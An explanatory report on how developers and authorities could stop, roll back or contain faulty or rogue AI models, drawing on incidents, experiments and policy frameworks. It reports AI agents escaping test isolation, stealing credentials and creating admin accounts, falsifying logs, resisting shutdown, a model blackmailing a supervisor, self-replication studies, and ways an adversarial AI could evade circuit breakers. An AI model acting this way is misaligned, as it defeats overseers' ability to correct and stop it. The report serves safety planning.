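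The rungs can fail together, so their failure rates should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the upper rungs could fail: the developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, it may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing staff or by feeding them false readings. A hostile AI would be a common cause of failure, like a fire at a reactor, except that it might disable the safeguards on purpose.

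### An agent in a leased data centre

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments from them, which it frames as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders do.

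Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm falsified logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has been creating new ones under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete list exists. The developer can't shut the model down because its licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. The firm could presumably stop its own software, but it sees no reason to in the falsified logs.

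At this point the building's operator probably has the best chance of shutting the model down. It knows which racks the firm leases and could cut their main and backup power without affecting other tenants. But the firm is a paying customer that believes nothing is wrong, and the evidence that something is wrong is in the records of hospitals and utilities the operator has never dealt with. A cautious operator would want a court order, and the agent would keep working while lawyers sought one.

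If the operator still refused, authorities could try to make internet carriers disconnect the building. They would have to reach every carrier that serves it, and the other tenants would lose their connections too. The agent would still be running, and could resume its work if anyone restored a single link. As a last step, the utility could cut power to the building, but the building's generators would then start.

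None of this requires an especially capable AI. Much of the delay arises because the developer understands the model, the firm has authority over it, and the building's operator controls the power, but the three have agreed on nothing in advance. A licence could fix part of this cheaply, for example by requiring the firm to let the operator cut power to its racks at the developer's request.

The white paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system because, in a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and cutting the power is unlikely to work against those.

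### Why cutting the power might stop nothing

The white paper lists five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

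The evidence is strongest for backup power. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running, and Virginia alone has had several such incidents. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation caused 60 data centres to disconnect at once, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. In February 2025, about 40 switched to backup generators after a fault on a high-voltage line, the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reports. In a larger event in July 2026, 3.1 gigawatts of data-centre demand left the grid in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

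Many data centres are designed to monitor the grid for disturbances and automatically switch to their own supplies until the power is stable again, as the blog MishTalk explains. A utility that disconnected a building to stop an AI would probably trigger the same switch. The backup can also last a long time. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small off-grid site in Virginia that fell back on diesel generators when its gas turbines were down for 24 hours. The article also cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. Cutting the grid connection would have little effect on those sites even if they had no backup.

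Electricity rules are written on the assumption that everyone wants the machines to stay on. Federal emergency orders have generally let power plants run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps, according to Spotlight PA (2026). PJM, the biggest American grid operator, has proposed forcing data centres off the grid when supplies run dangerously low, but they would switch to their backup generators, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. A court might eventually order a data centre disconnected for reasons other than a power shortage, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that this could take long enough for a rogue AI to copy itself elsewhere.

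A sudden disconnection can also hurt other people on the grid. The 2024 event left a surplus of 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent cascading outages. 404 Media reported that the flicker in July 2026 reached homes from Washington to Chicago. Both events were unplanned, and operators could probably manage the planned disconnection of one site much better if someone warned them.

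A more basic problem with the sixth rung is that the data centre's operator controls the generators. If the operator cooperates, it can switch off the machines without anyone disconnecting the grid. Otherwise, disconnecting the grid just starts the generators, and the authorities have to enter the building or block fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. This supports the white paper's conclusion that grid disconnection is at best a weak backstop, and that going to court is the realistic option when companies won't act voluntarily.

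Chips that need permission to run would avoid the generator problem. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid "operating license". An authority could then stop a model by withholding the licence, without entering the building. Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to build the mechanism into all of the most advanced ones.

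### What a shutdown capability needs besides a switch

A shutdown should be easiest on a developer's own research systems, because one company controls the model, the accounts and the logs. OpenAI had to stop models on its research systems in July 2026. Agents that it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report includes a detailed timeline of what happened next.

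| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security monitor raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account for itself |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a test problem they had been given |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account and block new runs of the test |
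| 23 July | Staff have reported every workload using this family of models as shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model involved and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Responders shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed |

The missed version shows why a developer needs an inventory of where each model is running, including test versions and models derived from it. OpenAI knew its own systems and was searching hard, yet it took ten days from the first alert to reach the last version. The inventory must also include credentials. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset. OpenAI had not issued those tokens, so it had to contact Hugging Face about replacing stolen credentials.

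Somebody also needs clear authority to stop the model. On 27 June, three weeks before the July shutdown, a monitor flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the same test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now clarifying who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. An order to stop must not depend on software that an agent can alter or a summary that an agent wrote, because the agent could then delay it.

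Stopping a model also requires controls and communication channels that it can't reach. On 19 July, the agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitor. An agent with those credentials could in principle interfere with the equipment that raised the alarm. A developer would therefore want to keep the stop controls on separate accounts and machines, and to give responders a way to talk to each other outside the company network.

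Finally, a developer should know from tests how long a stop takes. In this case, the first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Staff spent some of that time diagnosing the problem, and at first nobody knew about the link to Hugging Face. But the agents did serious damage to OpenAI's own security in those hours. Under the company's newer procedure, an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing when uncertain seems the right default. Axios reports that OpenAI ultimately wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The company also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, although it worked this out afterwards.

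Ending a run may not end its effects. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got back onto the internet by another route. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders need to remove what a model has written and stored before they restart anything, including other models.

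### Whether models resist being stopped

A well-designed shutdown works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, but many everyday shutdowns rely on the agent stopping when the user tells it to. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes what happened to Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents behave as intended. Her own agent began deleting her emails in bulk and continued despite repeated instructions to stop, so she had to cut it off another way.

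The most comprehensive experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, which first published it in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the models received a message that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

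Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after the researchers clarified that it should accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Its resistance dropped to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

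Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. The models had a task to finish and might not have understood that they were supposed to shut themselves down by asking for the next problem. When the two researchers explained this to three leading models, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist after hearing that, so this is fairly good evidence that self-preservation doesn't explain the resistance in those models.

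Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, that nothing in it involved significant harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and concludes that it is weak evidence about whether future models would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. That seems right, but the ambiguity explanation is only partly reassuring for emergency planning. People in an emergency give hurried and incomplete instructions, often to an agent that is partway through a task and has conflicting orders. A model that carries on because it misunderstood does the same damage in the meantime as one that carries on deliberately.

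In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was artificial, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But a model could use blackmail to prevent a shutdown without tampering with the stop control, and the defence is to let more than one person order a shutdown.

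There is also a theoretical reason to expect resistance. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved in 2024 that under certain assumptions an agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad points out that preferences can be conditional on a request, and gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Developers might be able to train models to respond to requests in this way, but the proof suggests they should not expect this to happen automatically.

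The rates above are for models that developers have since replaced. The July incident provides some evidence about newer ones, although it concerns breaking rules rather than resisting shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with both, which fits the view that surroundings and instructions greatly affect how models behave.

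### The cost of a sudden stop

The main model that OpenAI stopped in July was an internal prototype, so no customer depended on it. Shutting down a deployed model would cut off all its users at once. These might include a hospital that uses it to sort referrals, a utility that uses it to schedule repairs and a company that uses it to answer customers. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

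These harms make people hesitate to order a shutdown, because they are immediate and easy to blame on whoever gave the order. If a duty officer shuts down a model that hospitals rely on and the alarm turns out to be false, there will be identifiable patients who waited longer for care. If the alarm was real and the shutdown worked, there may be very little evidence that it prevented anything. The officer also probably works for a company that loses revenue every hour the model is off. As more services come to depend on a model, shutting it down becomes harder to order, quite possibly while the model is also becoming more dangerous. A hostile system could exploit this by making itself useful in as many essential services as possible.

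Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable. If so, preparing a hospital to work without the model would make the shutdown more credible as well as protect patients. Nobody has tested this on officials in a real AI emergency, but it is plausible, particularly for more drastic measures such as cutting off power across a region, which could affect life-support equipment.

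Stopping only part of a system also causes less disruption. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems, so it also allows a partial stop. A partial stop is sensible when the fault lies in one agent's permissions or instructions. It is much riskier when the fault may lie in the model's weights, because every other copy has the same weights and may behave the same way.

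For accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. A false alarm then causes only a short interruption, and the halt doesn't depend on someone being willing to order it. Against an adversarial AI, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate, escalating measures, because the AI would adapt to the response. It could learn what trips a circuit breaker and stay just below that level, or trip it so often that the operators raise the threshold.

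## Rolling back a model and restoring the services that used it

When a developer stops a faulty model, its users lose the services it provided. The quickest way to restore them is often a rollback, in which the developer replaces the model with an earlier version or returns its tasks to a backup system. Software companies routinely roll back ordinary updates, but rolling back a model is harder because engineers usually can't find a fault by reading the weights and may not know which earlier versions are free of it.

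### The six steps

In a rollback, responders detect the fault, choose an earlier version, test it, switch users' requests to it, preserve the faulty version and its logs for investigation, and tell users what happened.

OpenAI's rollback of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear to staff, and late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to partly fix it quickly. They began the full rollback on Monday. It took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing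 new faults. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Detection was the weak step. OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial both looked good before the launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. It still caught the fault within days, probably because so many people could see it.

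Subtler faults take longer to find and reverse. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which the company reversed after 34, 15 and 4 days. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its employees' use of the product. One bug kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning, and an unrelated change to the display hid this from staff in most sessions.

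The next step, choosing a version, depends on what is still available. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that their developers are about to retire. A developer may keep a retired model's weights, but it would need spare hardware and compatible software to put the model back into service. The newest version may not be the safest choice. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the model's October 2026 release because it had become worse about deceiving users and acting without authorisation. Catching the fault before release was much less disruptive than a rollback, since no customer had to switch back.

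Responders need the situations that exposed the fault so they can test whether it has been fixed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, after it got around several restrictions. Staff turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions, and replayed some of the original situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. The replays were imperfect because the model's behaviour is partly random and staff could not reconstruct every environment exactly.

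Before wiping the faulty system, responders should copy its weights, logs, system prompt and surrounding software so that they can still test it later. If the model is dangerous, someone may try to steal the copy, so responders should keep it offline and limit who can open it.

Users need to know when the faulty version was running and what it may have done, so they can check their own records. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be a subtle change, so it did not announce it in advance. It later said its release notes had contained too little information.

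### Corrections short of a rollback

A developer that can only leave a model running or withdraw it will tend to wait for strong evidence before withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a graduated set of restrictions for models already in use. Developers can combine these restrictions and target them at the fault.

| Correction | What the developer does | When it fits |
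|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocks suspected abusers, or admits only people on an approved list | A few identifiable people are misusing the model |
| Throttling | Caps the number of prompts, or of calls to other software | The harm grows with volume, as with mass disinformation |
| Disabling capabilities | Filters outputs, or removes tools and autonomy | The fault is confined to one ability |
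| Restricting uses | Bans the model from high-stakes work, or offers only narrower versions | Errors are tolerable in some settings but not in others |
| Suspending or withdrawing | Removes the model, temporarily or permanently | Nobody can confine the fault |

In one invented scenario, agents built on a company's model run a destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The company limits prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. In the other, attackers use a rival's leaked model to break through a company's filters faster than staff can repair them. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could hack into those accounts and withdraws the model completely. An approved list is useful only while the developer can trust the accounts on it.

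All these corrections require the developer to control access to the model, so they are largely unenforceable once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended that developers set thresholds for using the corrections and include the right to use them in customer contracts.

The developer must also have built tools for restricting particular users' access beforehand, as an episode in June 2026 showed. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June. On 12 June the US government, concerned about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that a narrow bypass justified a recall, but the company complied. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for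 everyone.

Access returned in stages. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is in effect a rollback for those requests only. However, the classifier also flags more harmless programming requests.

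Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. In June, Anthropic's customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. O'Brien and colleagues made the same point about two earlier withdrawals, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. These withdrawals are weak evidence that a company would withdraw a model that many services relied on.

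### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback changes which model answers new requests, but it does not undo what the faulty model has already done. Each kind of lasting effect needs its own remedy.

| Left by the faulty model | What responders have to do |
|---|---|
| Actions, such as payments, messages and deleted files | Reverse them one by one, where that is possible |
| Leaked data | Replace exposed passwords and keys, and warn the people affected; the data itself stays out |
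| Code it wrote | Find and review everything it contributed since the fault began |
| Successors it helped train | Trace which models used its outputs or code, then test or retrain them |
| Stolen or published weights | Look for copies running elsewhere |

A harmless case at OpenAI shows that pausing a model cannot undo the spread of an idea it has already published. A long-running internal model found an improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to report results only on the company's internal chat, but it got out of its isolated environment and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from a competitor's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A method of attacking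 hospital software could have spread the same way.

Developers can easily overlook a model's successors during a rollback because each has its own name and release history. If a model with a hidden fault writes practice problems for its successor and grades the answers, the successor may learn the fault, and rolling back the first model won't remove it from the successor. To find the affected models, a developer needs a record of which models contributed to which training runs.

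### When every saved copy has the fault

The longer a fault goes undiscovered, the more work all of this takes. A long enough delay can also make the rollback itself impossible.

Suppose a developer updates a model continuously. It saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, at the end of each week and deletes each checkpoint after eight weeks. A fault enters during week 3, and staff find it at the end of week 14. The last clean checkpoint dates from the end of week 2 and was deleted at the end of week 10. The remaining checkpoints, from weeks 7 to 14, all have the fault.

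How long a developer must keep checkpoints depends on how old the last clean one is when staff discover the fault. Let *D* be the detection delay (the time from the fault's entry to its discovery), *R* the time for which the developer keeps each checkpoint, and *T* the interval between checkpoints. The last clean checkpoint was saved no more than *T* before the fault entered, so it is between *D* and *D* + *T* old at discovery. A clean copy can survive only if *R* > *D*, and is certain to survive if *R* > *D* + *T*. In the example, the last clean copy would have been 12 weeks old, so the developer needed to keep checkpoints for more than 12 weeks.

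Deletion also has to stop as soon as somebody suspects a fault. Otherwise the last clean copy may expire while staff are still investigating.

Logs also need to be kept for longer than a fault might go unnoticed. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could study ways around the safeguards. The slowest of the Claude Code changes took 34 days to reverse. If a fault went unnoticed for that long, the records of its first four days would be gone.

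A developer can't know *D* in advance and will underestimate it from past incidents, because those include only the faults that somebody found. If a model was hiding its fault, *D* could be several years. Thinning out the copies as they age is better than keeping them all for a fixed period. For example, a developer could keep weekly checkpoints for six months, monthly ones for several years and every released version permanently.

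Storage is unlikely to stop a company from keeping old versions of a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so five years of monthly copies would need 120 terabytes, which is little for a company that rents or owns data centres. Storing the extra data needed to resume training from a checkpoint would multiply the total only a few times. Security is a more serious concern, since each additional copy is another that somebody could steal.

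Responders then have to work out which checkpoint is clean. If they have a reliable test for the fault, and the fault persists in every checkpoint after it first appears, they can test the middle checkpoint and discard half of the candidates each time. Five tests can search about 30 weekly checkpoints. But if the fault appears only in circumstances nobody has thought of, a faulty checkpoint can pass every test.

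A checkpoint saved before a fault appeared may still share its cause. Rolling back GPT-4o worked, probably because the update had caused the fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The earlier version predated those changes. By contrast, one of the Claude Code faults came from an instruction to keep answers short, which affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so switching between those models would not have helped. Similarly, a fault in a base model's original training data could affect every version built on that base. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether rolling back would solve the problem. If those versions are withdrawn, the service needs a different kind of backup.

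### Working without the model

Many organisations would turn to a competitor's model, but that model could fail at the same time. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the three services had overlapping outages within about three hours on 3 September 2026. None of the companies gave a clear cause. Shared cloud or network services may have failed, or users leaving one service may have overloaded the next. A planned withdrawal could cause the same kind of overload, because it would send many customers to the remaining providers at once. A competitor's model can also behave differently enough to break the software around it. Even Anthropic's engineers, who are moving between their own models, spend time adjusting Claude Code before each new release.

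A simpler backup shares less with the system it replaces. A hospital that uses a model to sort referrals could fall back on a short set of rules that puts anything the referring doctor marked urgent at the top of a list. The rules would sort less well than the model, but the hospital could check them beforehand and run them on its own computers.

Staff would then have to process the list by hand, and a backlog could build quickly. If the hospital receives 600 referrals a day and its remaining staff can handle 200, the backlog would reach 7,600 in 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension. If the restored model could process 1,000 a day, it would need another 19 days to clear the backlog while also handling new referrals. So a manual plan has to specify which cases staff will handle and which can wait. The hospital also has to keep enough people who know how to do the work and give them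 regular practice, because someone who has spent two years only approving a model's decisions may be slow or unreliable at making them alone.

O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer give priority to safety-critical customers, moving them to less capable systems or human operators as the model goes offline. These customers shouldn't necessarily be the first to get the model back, because a failed repair could hurt them most, and a hospital whose manual system is working can wait. A cautious developer would first restore the model to low-stakes users with limited permissions and watch for the old fault. It would then reconnect critical services, beginning with those whose backups were working worst.

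Before reconnecting, each service should compare its records with what happened while the model was faulty or absent. Staff may have manually paid an invoice that the model still lists as unpaid, and a restored agent working from the old list would pay it again.

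## Stopping copies that are outside the developer's control

A developer can stop or roll back only the copies of a model that it can reach. When a copy is running on somebody else's machines, responders first need to contain it by stopping it from acting or spreading. They then need to find every working copy and delete or disable it. How hard this is depends mostly on how the model got out and what it needs to keep running.

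### How a model comes to run elsewhere

A thief, perhaps a government or a criminal group, could copy the weights and would want to hide the copy, so the developer might not find out for months. The stolen model might stay in one foreign data centre, in which case responders would have only one copy to deal with but probably no legal way to reach it.

Many developers publish their models' weights deliberately. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), users can cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals. If people discover weaknesses later, the developer can't patch the copies it doesn't host. Removing every copy is unrealistic because many people hold legitimate ones, so responders could pursue only the copies that are doing harm.

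A model could also copy itself. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it act, and the two can run on different computers. If an agent that uses a closed model installs its software on a hijacked server, that software still sends every request to the developer, which can cut it off. To become independent, the agent has to steal its own weights or switch to a model whose weights are published, and switching is probably much easier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude and GPT agents that had no access to their own weights, so the agents installed copies of Qwen, a Chinese model with published weights. An emergency that began with one company's model could therefore continue with another's, and the first company's inventory of its own copies would be little help.

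### What a copy needs to keep running

A copy needs suitable hardware, electricity and, to act beyond its own machine, a network connection. It also needs either money to pay for these or unauthorised access to them.

The largest Qwen model in the tests by Air and colleagues takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two high-end AI chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent together. Two smaller versions each run on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 copies of either would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. An agent that rented chips would need a substantial income, and its payments would leave records that cloud companies and banks could search. An agent that hijacked computers would avoid paying rent, but it would have to find machines that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to replication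 outside the laboratory.

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Robots and factories would matter mainly to a system trying to operate without people for years, because existing computers wouldn't need replacing for some time. In the first weeks of an emergency, responders would have to focus mostly on computers and networks.

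### How well models can copy themselves

The best-known measure is RepliBench, AISI's set of tests for the skills that self-replication requires, such as passing the identity checks for a financial account and buying computing power. On the 11 of its 20 tests that AISI tracks over time, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

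These were separate, simplified tasks, and a real escape would require completing all of them in sequence. A model that passed each of four independent stages 60% of the time would pass all four about 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into a server, copy a published model onto it and start the copy. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests. The rates below exclude attempts in which the agent refused the task.

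| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Qwen3.6-27B, a small published model, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

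The researchers made the servers easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. So the experiment shows that models can carry out every step under easy conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find victims or avoid notice. However, developers have since released more capable models than any of those tested.

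An AI can also spread even when each attempt has a low chance of success. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) into an isolated test network. Individual break-ins often failed, but the worm had no single point of failure, and its copies kept returning to difficult targets until one attempt worked.

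Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They report that a model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of nine types of household and other internet-connected device. Models of up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable published model, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think that replication across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes could follow soon after. They estimate that such a population might double only every few days, but there would be no central point at which to shut it off.

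This forecast is uncertain. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), reported that the experiment also revealed significant challenges in making such a replicator work.

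Reviews of the evidence have been more cautious. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, systems at the time could not combine the relevant abilities over long periods in real environments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. But that rating rests on two studies from 2025, and the experiment by Air and colleagues has since demonstrated the complete sequence, which neither study did. The review still seems right that nobody has shown a model replicating for a sustained period while acquiring resources and evading detection in realistic conditions.

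AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself in its tests by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. A model might also copy itself to complete a task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to maintain a service while an automated process keeps scaling it down, and making more copies is one way to keep the service available. Whether a model would copy itself without being told to matters little if a person deliberately sets a published model loose, since that person can give the instruction.

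### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher bases a wider framework on the choice between circuit breakers for accidents and escalation against an adversarial AI. Responders can reset circuit breakers quickly because disconnecting the systems from each other usually ends an accident, but they keep escalating measures in force until they have verified that it is safe to relax them. Each kind of response has three classes, based on how much infrastructure it disrupts.

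| Class | Disruption | Breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Significant parts of the computing and network infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing power | Shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks, an international response |
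| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

A breaker should fail safe, so that the system disconnects if something disables the breaker. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

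The framework sorts adversarial systems by their capability and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A weak system with little reach is a nuisance. A capable system that has only just escaped still depends on a few identifiable machines, and responders have their best chance of stopping it during this period, which Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". A swarm of agents with modest capabilities, spread over consumer devices, is hard to eradicate because there are so many of them. The worst case is a capable system that has already spread widely and prepared for the response.

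Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and the swarm might not. Shutting down every large data centre in a country would do little to stop a model running on television boxes, and would take away computing power that the defenders need.

Gruetzemacher proposes moving to a higher class when the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage that the higher class would cause. This is a reasonable test of proportion, but responders would escalate too late if they counted only damage that had already happened, because a population of copies that doubles every five days grows 64-fold in a month. Nuclear authorities avoid this problem by basing evacuation on the projected dose, which is the dose people would receive if nobody acted. An AI threshold would also have to use projected damage.

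Responders also need to know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell. One cautious approach would be to let breakers trip automatically but require a person to approve the reset. Interruptions after accidents would then last somewhat longer, but an adversary couldn't simply wait for the system to come back on.

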